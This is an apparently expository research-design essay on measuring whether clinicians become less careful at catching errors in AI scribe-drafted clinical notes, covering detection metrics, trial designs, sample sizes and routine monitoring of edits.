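To calculate d′ for each type of error, researchers also need its false-alarm rate. A correct note has no error type, so a reviewer who flags one has to say what kind of error she suspects. If she flags a correct dose as wrong, that flag counts as a false alarm for inaccuracies. Without this information, researchers can still report a detection rate for each type, but if she catches fewer omissions, they can't tell whether she has become worse at recognising them or just less inclined to report them.

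Scoring also needs to account for severity. In the Davis pilot, described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it. A research team could use such ratings as weights, so that missing an allergy error lowers a reviewer's score more than missing a wrong date.

Two reviewers could each catch 28 of the 40 errors in the set. The first catches 14 of the 24 serious errors, which could change care, and 14 of the 16 minor ones, which only make the record worse. The second catches 20 serious errors and 8 minor ones. If a serious error counts five times as much as a minor one, the first reviewer scores 62% and the second 79%. If it counts twice as much, they score 66% and 75%.

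Choosing weights requires a judgement about harm, and a rating of 4 doesn't necessarily mean twice the harm of a 2. It is therefore better to report detection of serious errors separately and use the weighted score as a supplement, with weights chosen before the team sees the results. False alarms also differ in severity. Most take a few seconds to check, but a reviewer who changes a correct dose to a wrong one creates a serious error.

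### Whether reviewers know what they miss

A tired doctor can put off the remaining notes until morning, but she has no reason to if she doesn't notice that her reviews are getting worse. The exercises that Raka and colleagues propose for trainees would test whether they notice such a decline, by comparing their confidence with how many errors they catch.

Researchers can similarly ask reviewers how sure they are that each note is now correct. In the worked example, the reviewer passes 102 notes at the start, and 90 of them (88%) are free of errors. Later she passes 117 notes if her false alarms fell, or 110 if they didn't, and 82% to 83% of them are free of errors. If she says she is 90% sure of each note both times, her confidence is about right at the start but too high later.

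The percentage of signed notes that are correct depends on how many drafts contain errors, so it would be higher in a clinic with a more accurate scribe, even if the reviewer missed the same share of errors. If 18% of the notes a reviewer signs in a study are wrong, researchers therefore shouldn't tell her that 18% of the notes she signs in practice are wrong.

A reviewer's average confidence can also match her accuracy when she has no idea which of her judgements are wrong. If she said 88% for every note, she would match her results at the start, but her ratings wouldn't help her decide which notes to check again. Maniscalco and Lau, in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, describe meta-d′, a measure on the same scale as d′ that shows how well confidence separates correct judgements from incorrect ones, regardless of how confident the reviewer is overall. If her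 meta-d′ falls while her d′ stays the same, she still finds as many errors for a given number of false alarms, but she has become worse at judging which notes to recheck.

### Judging both versions of a note

A reviewer who flags every dose will catch the wrong ones but also flag correct ones. To detect this, researchers can give her the wrong and corrected versions of the same note and count a success only if she flags the first and passes the second. Zhang and Beheshti (2026) developed this kind of scoring for language models that check clinical notes in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*. They call the share of pairs in which the model judges both versions correctly the Both-Correct Rate.

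They tested 15 openly available models on notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. Random guessing would get both versions right in about 25% of pairs, and 13 of the models averaged less. One small model flagged 94% of the wrong notes but also 93% of the correct ones, and judged both versions correctly in fewer than 5% of pairs. On one English collection, the three models with the highest F1 scores had the three lowest Both-Correct Rates. F1 is a common measure that counts the errors a model catches but not the correct notes it passes. The 15 models were fairly small. GPT-5 mini, which they tested only on that English collection, reached a Both-Correct Rate of 42%, and newer models may do better.

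The Both-Correct Rate can't exceed either the detection rate or the share of correct notes that the reviewer passes. If the reviewer judges the two versions independently, it should equal the product of the two. The language models reached only 73% of that product on average, because they tended to give both versions the same verdict. In pairs from the same English collection where a model flagged both versions, it cited the erroneous sentence in the version that contained the error about 70% of the time.

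For the reviewer in the worked example, independent judgements would give these results:

| Her judgement of the pair | At the start | Later, with fewer false alarms | Later, with as many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions correct | 63% | 48.5% | 45% |
| Flags neither | 27% | 48.5% | 45% |
| Flags both | 7% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Flags only the corrected version | 3% | 1.5% | 5% |

Her Both-Correct Rate falls in both cases, although her discrimination falls in only one. The measure is useful for identifying reviewers who flag almost everything or almost nothing, but it can't replace d′ and c in a study of decline.

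The method is also harder to use with human reviewers, because they may remember one version of a note when they read the other. A language model judged each version without access to the other. A clinician who reads that the dose is 20 mg and sees 10 mg a few minutes later may realise that one of the notes must be wrong. Researchers could put several weeks between the two versions, but her vigilance might change in that time, and if she conducted the visit herself, she will remember less of it. They would need to show the wrong version first for half of the pairs and the corrected version first for the other half, and give no feedback until she has seen both.

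A more practical option is to divide the versions between reviewers. One group sees the wrong version of notes 1 to 20 and the corrected version of notes 21 to 40, and the other group sees the reverse. The team already has both versions because it corrected every draft before planting the errors. Nobody reads the same note twice, and researchers can compare how often clinicians flag the same sentence when it is right and when it is wrong. However, they can't calculate a Both-Correct Rate for any one clinician this way.

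Researchers could also show a reviewer both versions side by side and ask which is wrong. Because she has to choose one, her reluctance to flag no longer matters. In the worked example, her expected score would stay at about 90% if only her criterion had changed, and fall to 82% if she had lost discrimination. But she would know that there is an error and could locate it by comparing the versions, so her score would be weak evidence of whether she would have noticed it in an ordinary review. The method is especially unsuitable for omissions. Zhang and Beheshti suggest pairing an incomplete note with a complete one, though they tested only errors that replaced correct text. A clinician who sees those two notes together can find the missing breathlessness by comparing the texts, without remembering anything about the patient.

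## Designing an experiment that can show a decline

Once a team has notes, an answer key and scoring rules, it has to decide who reviews which notes, and when. That depends on which kind of decline it wants to measure, so the team should choose one before recruiting reviewers.

### Comparing AI drafts with human writing

Researchers can test whether clinicians miss more errors in AI drafts than in human writing by randomly assigning them to review AI drafts, colleagues' drafts or notes they wrote themselves. For each recorded visit, an AI scribe drafts one note and a doctor writes another. The team corrects both against the fact sheet and plants the same error in each. If both versions give lisinopril as 20 mg instead of 10 mg, a real difference in detection has to come from the surrounding text or from what reviewers believe about its author. The team could separate these two causes by varying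 what it tells reviewers about the author. This misleads some participants, so an ethics committee would have to approve it.

Self-written notes are harder to include. Most mistakes in a doctor's own note are ones she didn't notice while writing or details she misremembered, so she'll probably miss them when she rereads it. The team could plant errors by changing a number or deleting a line before she signs, but she may recognise a longer insertion as someone else's writing. Counting the errors left in the signed notes in all three groups is simpler. This count shows which way of working produces the safest record, but it doesn't measure the detection rate, because a note can end up accurate without the reviewer having caught anything.

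The experiment would need fewer participants if each clinician reviewed every kind of note. But a clinician who has just found a made-up examination in an AI draft may read a colleague's note more suspiciously afterwards. The team would need to randomise which kind comes first and check whether the order affects the results.

### Comparing early and late drafts in one sitting

Researchers measure a decline within a session by giving each clinician a run of drafts in random order. A run of 60 drafts with 12 errors could have four errors in each group of 20. Across clinicians, each error should appear early in the run as often as late.

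In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) re-analysed six radiology studies for changes during a reading session. The share of abnormal cases that readers detected fell by 8 percentage points over 100 chest x-rays and by 41 points over 100 CT scans, but rose by 15 points over 27 mammograms. None of the six studies was designed to measure such changes. Most used only a few case orders, and one showed everyone 30 easier cases before 30 harder ones. The CT study also limited the time for each case, which may have made its decline steeper. Clinicians in a note study should therefore set their own pace, as they do at work.

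The large English mammogram trial handled case order better. Its protocol is Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*. Software randomly chose the order for each batch of about 40 women's mammograms. When both experts read a batch in the same order, the software sometimes reversed it for both, so an expert reading backwards couldn't tell whether the other was too. A note study could likewise give one clinician drafts 1 to 60 and another the same drafts from 60 to 1.

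Session length also matters, because a decline over 100 drafts would matter little for a doctor who never reviews more than 20 at a time. If the team uses long sessions, it can give a random half of the clinicians a break in the middle. If those clinicians then catch a larger share of errors than the others, that would suggest fatigue rather than the prevalence effect.

### Why the timing of tests matters

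Suppose a doctor catches 70% of errors before she starts to use a scribe, and her detection rate then falls towards a floor of 45%. Half of the remaining gap closes with every 200 notes she reviews. These figures are invented, since no published study appears to have measured the real ones. After n notes, her detection rate is:

detection rate = 45% + 25% × (½)^(n ÷ 200)

This gives 57.5% after 200 notes and about 51% after 400. The table compares her with two doctors who have the same starting point and floor but decline at different speeds.

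| Half the gap closes every | At the start | After 100 notes | After 200 | After 400 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 notes | 70% | 57.5% | 51% | 47% | 45% |
| 200 notes | 70% | 63% | 57.5% | 51% | 46% |
| 400 notes | 70% | 66% | 63% | 57.5% | 49% |

If researchers tested these doctors only at the start and after 1,000 notes, they would see a large fall in each but could not tell who declined fastest. One test after 200 notes wouldn't be enough either. The doctor in the middle row would score 57.5%, but so would a doctor whose floor is 55% and who halves her remaining distance from it every 77 notes. She has only 2.5 points left to lose, whereas the doctor in the middle row has 12.5.

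Tests before first use and after about 100, 400 and 1,000 notes would distinguish these curves, given enough clinicians. The test before first use is essential because some of the decline could happen within days. The later tests should be scheduled by the number of notes reviewed as well as by date, because doctors use the scribe at different rates. A doctor who uses it for all of her 20 daily visits reaches 1,000 notes in ten weeks, while one who uses it for 30% of visits needs about 33 weeks.

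### Randomising when clinicians start

A clinician could also catch fewer errors over those months because the clinic got busier or the supplier changed the software. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2025), in *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary*, distinguish calendar time, which runs from the start of the study, from exposure time, which runs from the moment a participant starts the treatment. The two are identical if everyone starts on the same day. In a stepped-wedge trial, participants start at different, randomly chosen times, so researchers can separate the two.

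Suppose three groups get the scribe in January, March and May, and the supplier updates it in June. If detection falls in all three groups in June, the update is a likely cause. If it falls in each group two months after that group started, experience with the scribe is the more likely cause. The first pattern follows calendar time and the second follows time since starting the scribe. Lee and colleagues show that if an effect changes along one of these timescales and researchers model the other, the estimate can have the wrong sign.

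A trial with staggered starts needs more participants if researchers don't assume that the effect is immediate and constant. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2026), in *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies*, calculated that it usually needs 1.5 to 3 times as many, and sometimes far more. Long-term effects were especially hard to estimate, because few participants reach a long exposure while others are still waiting to start. Extra measurements before anyone started helped considerably, but extra ones at the end added little. These calculations cover continuous outcomes measured in different people each time, so the exact increase would differ for clinicians who take repeated tests.

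Kenny and colleagues suggest considering ordinary parallel groups when effects last. A study of declining detection could combine the two designs by giving some clinicians the scribe at once, some after three months and the rest only after the final test. The last group would take every test on the same dates as the others, reviewing AI drafts in the tests but not in their daily work. This would show how scores change without daily use of the scribe.

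Health systems can run such trials. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) describes a 24-week trial at the University of Wisconsin that randomly assigned 66 clinicians to three start dates, with their well-being as the main outcome. Before the trial, a change to the note template removed the automatic list of diagnoses, and the accuracy of diagnostic coding fell from 79% to 35%. It recovered after the team restored the list and trained users. In a detection study where everyone started at the same time, a drop like this could be mistaken for clinicians losing interest in checking diagnoses.

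### What existing trials could have measured

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to usual care for two months. Researchers measured time spent on notes and asked about burnout and accuracy, but did not test whether physicians caught errors. A later registered analysis, UCLA Health's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026), is about patients' experience.

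Adding a detection test would have been useful, but it might not have shown whether detection declined. Physicians used the scribes in only 33.5% and 29.5% of visits, or roughly 90 to 105 notes per physician in each scribe group if the groups were of equal size. On the invented curve, detection would have fallen only from 70% to about 63%, a small difference that could be hard to find with about 79 physicians per group. Finding no clear decline could have meant that physicians stayed watchful, or that they hadn't yet reviewed enough drafts to become careless.

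Some registered trials plant errors. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned to give one group of physicians ChatGPT-4o advice that contained deliberate mistakes in some cases. Their trial measures how much wrong advice misleads diagnostic reasoning, not whether note reviewers become less careful over months.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) comes closer to the design needed here because it tracks clinicians over time with and without an AI tool. The tool, AI Consult, checks clinicians' work and gives a red, yellow or green response. In the group that saw these responses, the first response in a visit became less likely to be red over time. The clinicians had apparently learned to avoid common mistakes without being prompted, so experience with AI can also make people more careful.

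An AI scribe reverses these roles, since the AI writes the note and the clinician checks it. The tool's ratings are also only a rough guide to real errors. Reviewing physicians found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of visits that ended with a red rating for diagnosis, but also in 20.5% of those that ended with a green one. A study with seeded errors avoids this problem because researchers know where they put the errors.

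### How realistic the review should be

In the most realistic test, a clinician sees an actor playing a patient and then reviews the scribe's draft. This is also the most expensive option, because forty visits of 15 minutes take ten hours per clinician, or 680 hours of acting for 68 clinicians. Recordings are cheaper because everyone can watch the same ones, but someone who only watches a visit didn't choose the dose or decide to put off examining the chest until the next visit. Transcripts are cheaper still, but a reviewer who has one beside the draft can compare the two line by line, which probably makes omissions much easier to find. The team could use recordings for the main test and have some of the clinicians also do a few live visits, to see whether they catch a similar share of errors.

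The delay between the visit and the review should be the same in every test, or worse memory could look like declining vigilance. But using a scribe may lead doctors to put off their reviews, and a fixed delay would hide any decline this causes. To estimate the effect of longer waits, the team can record how long participants wait in their ordinary work, and randomly assign some test reviews to happen immediately and others several hours later.

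Clinicians with unlimited time may check so carefully that the experiment shows no decline. The NYU residents had three minutes per summary, but a limit on each note stops reviewers from deciding where to spend their time. Allowing 40 minutes for 20 notes, with a few patient messages to answer along the way, would be more realistic. A clinician could then skim every note, or skim the simple ones and spend five minutes on a complicated one.

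### What clinicians should know about the errors

Clinicians have to know they are in a study, but telling them how many errors to expect can change how they work. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* describes two studies in which 22 experienced radiologists read 30 chest x-rays, 15 of them abnormal. Researchers told them to expect 9, 15 or 22 abnormal images. As the expected number rose, the average time spent on a normal image went from 8–10 to 17–18 seconds.

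Looking longer doesn't always improve accuracy. Mallett and colleagues note in a conference abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* that in earlier eye-tracking studies of chest x-rays, readers who expected more disease looked for longer but were no more accurate. Extra time may be more useful to a doctor reviewing a note, because she can use it to recall the visit or open the patient's record.

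The team could tell participants that the study is about how clinicians review notes and that the drafts may contain errors, as ordinary drafts do. It should give every group the same explanation and withhold the number of errors until the study ends.

Feedback should wait until then too. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, experts and novices looking for blast cells, a type of immature blood cell, adjusted their response criterion to how common the cells were, but only when they received feedback. The feedback didn't improve their discrimination in the main experiment. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, found that the prevalence and feedback in one set of images affected decisions about the next.

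A test with many errors and immediate feedback could work as training, like the bursts of frequent targets that helped people in Wolfe's search experiments. Telling clinicians their scores after the first test might therefore prevent the decline that researchers hope to measure. Withholding scores doesn't remove the problem completely, because a clinician who notices three wrong doses in ten notes can infer that errors are common.

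### How often errors should appear

Researchers need many errors to measure detection precisely, but reviewers who keep finding errors may become suspicious. The table shows how many notes a clinician has to review to encounter eight seeded errors if no note contains more than one.

| Share of notes with a seeded error | Notes per clinician | Time at three minutes per note |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 160 | 8 hours |
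| 10% | 80 | 4 hours |
| 20% | 40 | 2 hours |
| 50% | 16 | 48 minutes |

Four tests at 5% would take each clinician 32 hours, not counting the time to watch the visits. Few clinicians would agree to that. At 50% the tests would be short, but clearly unlike ordinary work.

Evans and colleagues faced the same conflict when they compared how well radiologists detected cancers in the clinic and in the laboratory. They concluded that the ideal experiment was impossible. If they had added enough cancers to make up 50%, or even 10%, of the clinic's cases, the radiologists would have noticed at once. A laboratory test with cancer in about 1% of cases would have needed thousands of normal mammograms. They instead added so few cases to the clinic's work that each radiologist saw only about eight, half of them without cancer on average. None of the radiologists reported recognising an added case, but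 with so few cases each, the researchers had to analyse the whole practice as if it were one reader.

Frequent errors in the test notes can hide a decline, even if the comparison is fair because every group sees the same number. Suppose months of good drafts have lowered detection to 55% of errors among clinicians with an AI scribe, while those without one would catch 70%. After seeing three obvious errors in the first ten test notes, both groups start to check everything and catch 75%. The trial then finds no difference, although the clinicians with a scribe have become less careful at work.

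Frequent errors can also raise the detection rate without making reviewers better at telling errors from correct text. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, researchers added extra targets to a search task that simulated breast screening. Participants found more targets, but in one experiment their false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and their discrimination did not improve.

Frequent errors don't always put people on guard, though. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 (30%) were wrong. Even very experienced readers rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. Nobody knows whether note reviewers would be as slow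 to become suspicious.

Researchers can reduce the conflict by recruiting more clinicians and giving each of them fewer errors. In the extreme case, each clinician would review a run of sound notes and then one with a serious error. No earlier planted error could have alerted her, but the team would get only one useful result from each clinician. In a longer test, researchers can put the first serious error after a run of sound notes and analyse it separately. If clinicians catch 50% of first errors and 75% of later ones of equal difficulty, the planted errors have probably made them more watchful.

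The right frequency also depends on the kind of error. Most real drafts contain at least a minor error by the strict count that Fox and colleagues tried, so a test set with 95% flawless notes would look unusually clean. The team could plant serious errors in 5% to 10% of notes and leave the scribe's own minor errors in place. It would have to label those minor errors in advance so that flagging one doesn't count as a false alarm. If it has the money, it can also randomly assign some clinicians to a set where serious errors are more frequent and measure how much that changes detection.

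### How many clinicians the study needs

Suppose researchers want to compare a group that catches 70% of errors with one that catches 55%. They want an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists (80% power), and a 5% risk of a false positive in a two-sided test. A standard approximation gives the number of error opportunities, meaning chances for a clinician to catch or miss a seeded error, in each group:

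n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.70 and p₂ is 0.55. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. The result is 7.85 × 0.4575 ÷ 0.0225, or about 160 opportunities per group.

This would be enough if every opportunity involved a different clinician. Eight judgements by one clinician carry less information than eight by different clinicians, because some clinicians tend to catch more errors than others. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how similar judgements by the same clinician are. An ICC of 0.1 means that differences between clinicians account for a tenth of the variation in whether errors are caught. With an average detection rate of 70%, about two thirds of clinicians would then have true rates between roughly 56% and 84%.

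To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of errors per clinician. With eight errors per clinician and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1.7, so each group needs about 272 errors, or 34 clinicians. In the English mammogram trial, the clusters were batches rather than clinicians and the ICC was only about 0.002, so the same correction increased the sample by 9%.

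| Errors per clinician | Opportunities per group | Clinicians per group | Notes per clinician at 5% | Total reviews per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 | 20 | 3,200 |
| 4 | 208 | 52 | 80 | 4,160 |
| 8 | 272 | 34 | 160 | 5,440 |
| 16 | 400 | 25 | 320 | 8,000 |

Doubling the errors per clinician from 8 to 16 reduces each group by only nine clinicians and doubles the work for each participant. If clinicians are willing to take part but can't spare a full day, four errors each is a better choice.

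The ICC of 0.1 is an assumption that a pilot should check. With eight errors per clinician, the study would need 27 clinicians per group if the ICC were 0.05 and 48 if it were 0.2. The size of the fall affects the sample size even more, and detecting a drop from 70% to 60% would require about 75 clinicians per group. If 15% of clinicians are likely to leave before the final test, a team that needs 34 per group should recruit 40.

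These numbers are for comparing two groups at one test. A study of decline also has each clinician's score from before the scribe, and the number of clinicians needed depends on how researchers use that score. If they subtract it from the last score, the result contains the chance variation in both, and they would need about 36 clinicians per group instead of 34. If they use it in a regression as a predictor of the last score, they would need about 27. Both figures assume that careful clinicians stay more careful than their colleagues throughout. Estimating the whole curve of decline, or a separate decline for each type of error, would take more clinicians. For staggered starts, *Sample Size Calculations for Stepped Wedge Designs* presents a method and free software that allow the effect to change with exposure.

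### Analysing repeated tests

Averaging each group's scores at each test would waste information, because errors differ in difficulty and the same clinicians appear several times. A mixed-effects model handles both. It predicts whether a particular clinician catches a particular error at a particular test:

log-odds of a catch = calendar period + exposure to the scribe + clinician + error

The odds of a catch are the chance of catching an error divided by the chance of missing it. A 70% detection rate means odds of 7 to 3. The model uses the logarithm of the odds so that the predicted detection rate always stays between 0% and 100%.

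The calendar term covers anything that affects everyone at a given test, such as a busy winter or growing familiarity with the task. The exposure term is the effect the researchers want to measure. It's zero until a clinician gets the scribe, then takes a separate value at each stage, such as after 100, 400 and 1,000 notes. Stepped-wedge trials have traditionally used a single value for the whole period after the start. With a single value here, the analysis could not show a gradual decline, because it would treat any drop in detection as immediate and constant.

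The clinician and error terms are "random effects", which means the model treats the clinicians and the errors as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each group varies. This reduces the influence of one very easy error on the result. It also lets the conclusions apply beyond the 40 errors in the set, as long as those errors resemble the ones scribes make.

Researchers can also let the exposure effect vary between clinicians. If half of the clinicians go from catching 70% of errors to catching 40%, and the other half stay at 70%, the average falls to 55%, just as it would if everyone declined by 15 points. A hospital might find and help the clinicians who declined if only some did, but change the review process if everyone did. Eight errors per test are too few to identify those clinicians reliably, but the model can estimate how much the decline varies across the group.

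To find out why detection fell, researchers also need to include the correct notes in the model. If they use the bell-curve scale used for d′ instead of log-odds, they can estimate changes in discrimination and in the response criterion together.

The main analysis should compare clinicians by their assigned start date, regardless of how much they used the scribe. Comparing heavy users with light users is less reliable, because clinicians who trust the scribe may both use it more and check its drafts less. Researchers should still record how many drafts each clinician reviewed, because a finding of no decline could mean either that the scribe did no harm or that hardly anyone used it.

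### What can imitate or hide a decline

Even a randomised study can mistake something else for a decline, or miss a real one.

| Problem | Effect on the result | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians get better at the test through practice | Hides a decline | Test clinicians without a scribe on the same dates |
| Clinicians who leave differ from those who stay | Hides or imitates one | Keep testing people who stop using the scribe; compare leavers' first scores with everyone else's |
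| Later tests have easier or harder errors | Hides or imitates one | Give the tests in a different random order to each clinician |
| Better drafts leave fewer errors to correct | Imitates one if researchers count corrections | Score the share of known errors caught, on the same set of test notes |
| Clinics become busier | Imitates one | Compare groups tested at the same time |
| Clinicians in the comparison group use another AI tool | Hides the scribe's effect | Ask about other tools at every test |
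| Clinicians check more carefully because researchers are watching | Hides one | Reveal little about the errors; test under ordinary time pressure |

Dropout can lower the average catch rate even when no clinician has gotten worse. Suppose 20 clinicians always catch 80% of errors and another 20 always catch 60%, for an average of 70%. If ten of the better reviewers leave because they are tired of the tests, the average falls to about 67%. The mixed-effects model reduces this problem by using each clinician's earlier scores, but it can't correct for dropout when clinicians leave because their checking has recently become worse and those results never reach the researchers.

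The hardest problem to remove is that participants know they are being watched. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, who analysed the million mammograms, found 608 studies on the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline but only four earlier ones that had looked for it in real work. Two of those four mixed simulated targets into live tasks. Sixteen radar operators showed no decline when researchers added simulated aircraft data to real air traffic, and baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour detected as many simulated threats as those limited to 20 minutes. In a note experiment, knowing that no patient will receive a wrong dose they miss could make participants less careful than usual, while knowing that someone will count their misses could make them more careful. Their detection rate may therefore differ from their rate at work, even if the trial correctly measures the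 difference between groups.

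## Monitoring review in routine practice

Most health systems will never run a trial of how well their clinicians check AI drafts, but they already have some relevant data: the scribe's draft, the signed note, and logs of when someone opened, changed and signed it. From these, a health system can calculate how much text clinicians change, how many notes they sign unedited, how long they spend editing and how long they wait before signing. These figures don't show how many errors clinicians missed, so someone also has to check the signed notes against the visits.

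### Ratings and edits in the Davis pilot

The pilot at the University of California, Davis collected physicians' ratings of AI drafts and data on their edits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that 31 volunteer physicians created 7,545 notes with an AI scribe in July and August 2024. The organisers asked each physician to rate 20 drafts, but most rated fewer, typically about 11, for a total of 356. They usually rated a draft on the day of the visit, about four hours after it ended, and scored each error's potential harm from 0 to 5.

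| Type of error | Drafts with this error (of 356) | Drafts where it scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |
| Any of these | 114 (32.0%) | 19 (5.3%) |

An accidental inclusion is something someone said that the draft got wrong or attributed to the wrong person. One draft, for example, listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were more often serious. Some omissions were serious too; one draft left out a patient's weight loss, fatigue and change of medication.

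The scribe's supplier measured editing by dividing the number of words that physicians inserted, replaced or deleted by the length of the final note. Technical problems limited these data to 960 notes. The median proportion edited was 9.0%, and physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Physicians edited about 85% of these notes, although they reported errors in only 32% of the drafts they rated. If both samples are typical, they edited at least 53% of notes without having any error to report. In an extreme case, the three ear, nose and throat specialists gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they rated, yet changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data.

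The 143 unedited notes are harder to interpret because nobody checked them for errors. A physician may have read a sound draft carefully or signed a faulty one unread. If these notes had errors as often as the rated drafts, about 46 went into the record with an error, including about eight with a serious one. The true numbers are probably lower, since physicians have more reason to leave a good draft unedited.

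The Davis team recommends tracking over time what share of notes clinicians edit heavily and what share they leave unedited, as an early sign of changing vigilance. This takes few resources and could alert a hospital to a problem, but the hospital would still have to find out why the shares had changed.

### What editing time leaves out

Editing time seems to be a closer measure of attention than the number of changed words, but it depends on when timing starts and stops. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 emergency departments at Inova, a Virginia health system. Clinicians chose when to use the scribe, so the researchers could compare each clinician's AI-assisted notes with that clinician's ordinary notes.

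Among 164 clinicians, Kashiouris and colleagues found a median editing time of 19.2 minutes for AI-assisted notes and 18.4 minutes for ordinary notes. The median within-clinician difference was 0.17 minutes (about ten seconds), with a 95% confidence interval from one minute less to about a minute and a half more. The study did not assess whether the notes were accurate, so similar editing times don't show that clinicians checked the AI drafts adequately.

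The researchers started measuring editing time at the first keystroke or click after a first draft existed, and didn't count periods of more than a minute without keyboard or mouse activity. If a clinician read the whole draft before clicking on it, that reading time wasn't counted. The researchers also excluded notes with text but an editing time of zero as implausible, but clinicians could have signed some of these notes without any review.

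In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) instead timed clinicians at the healthcare provider Capio in Sweden from the first edit to the last, including any pauses. If a doctor reads a draft for 50 seconds, takes 5 seconds to correct a dose, then reads for another 50 seconds and signs, her review takes 105 seconds, but the Inova method records about 55 and the Capio method about 5.

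The median in Sweden was 93 seconds. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. Clinicians may check more carefully when they know researchers are testing them, but the notes and the timing methods also differed.

A better use of time data is to look for notes that clinicians signed faster than anyone could have read them. At an ordinary adult reading speed of 238 words a minute, a 168-word draft takes about 42 seconds. A doctor who signs such a draft eight seconds after opening it can't have read it properly, unless she had already read it elsewhere. A longer time is much weaker evidence that she did read it, because she may have been doing something else while the draft was open.

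The wait before signing a note matters mostly because clinicians' memory of the visit fades. At Inova, clinicians finished AI-assisted notes 3.4 hours earlier for admitted patients and 6.0 hours earlier for discharged ones, which could help them notice omissions. If clinicians start to wait longer, the hospital has reason to audit their notes, but the delay alone doesn't show that they are missing more errors.

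### What clinicians change, and why

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with signed notes at the University of California, Irvine. Eight coders classified 713 edited passages from a selection of 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. A passage could fall into several categories. Tests, procedures or other orders were involved in 40.0% of passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Changes in terminology (11.6%) and in tone or certainty (7.2%) were much less common.

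A change in clinical content isn't always a correction, so this result may not mean that clinicians mostly correct facts. Replacing "cramping" with "cramping at night" makes a vague statement more precise, while changing an epilepsy drug's dose from "one pump" to 500 mg looks like a real correction. Guo and colleagues did not check the drafts or the signed notes against recordings, so they couldn't count how many edits fixed errors or how many errors remained.

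The same group also asked 30 clinicians why they edit (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*). Twenty-six mentioned making notes more professional or quicker to read, 25 mentioned details their specialty needs, and 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidential requirements. Only 17 mentioned protecting the record from factual errors. These are counts of people rather than edits, but they show that many edits can have little to do with catching mistakes.

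A neurosurgeon, for instance, makes sure the note states how many weeks of physical therapy a patient has had, because an insurer may refuse to approve an operation if that detail is missing. Other clinicians change "due to" to "likely due to" so that they don't claim more than they know. Clinicians also do a lot of rewording because AI drafts often use everyday language, as Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*. But some interviewees described serious errors, including a draft that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own.

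Edits are more informative when compared with a transcript. Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, had the transcript, draft and signed note for 248 emergency visits in Melbourne. Clinicians made 872 additions to the drafts, 722 of which (83%) contained information from the transcript. They evidently noticed and restored a lot that the scribe had left out. But the researchers didn't count the relevant facts missing from both the draft and the signed note, so we don't know what share of the omissions the clinicians caught.

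### Why fewer edits do not prove less vigilance

Edits can become rarer because the drafts get better. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* noticed that after upgrades their scribe wrote more formally and repeated diagnoses less often. Clinicians also learn to work with the software. Several in the Irvine interviews now say aloud what they see, such as a rash on the right arm, so that the scribe can record it and they have less to add later.

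The number of edits can also stay almost the same while clinicians miss many more errors. The table gives invented figures for 100 drafts at the start and for two possible situations a year later.

| | At the start | Later, with better drafts | Later, with weaker checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the drafts | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Errors corrected | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Edits for style, detail or billing | 200 | 100 | 200 |
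| All edits | 224 | 112 | 212 |
| Share of errors corrected | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Errors left in signed notes | 16 | 8 | 28 |

The number of edits halves when drafts improve, even though clinicians check them as carefully as before. If clinicians instead check less carefully, they correct half as many errors but make only 5% fewer edits in total. A hospital that tracked only edits would therefore investigate the improvement in drafts rather than the decline in checking.

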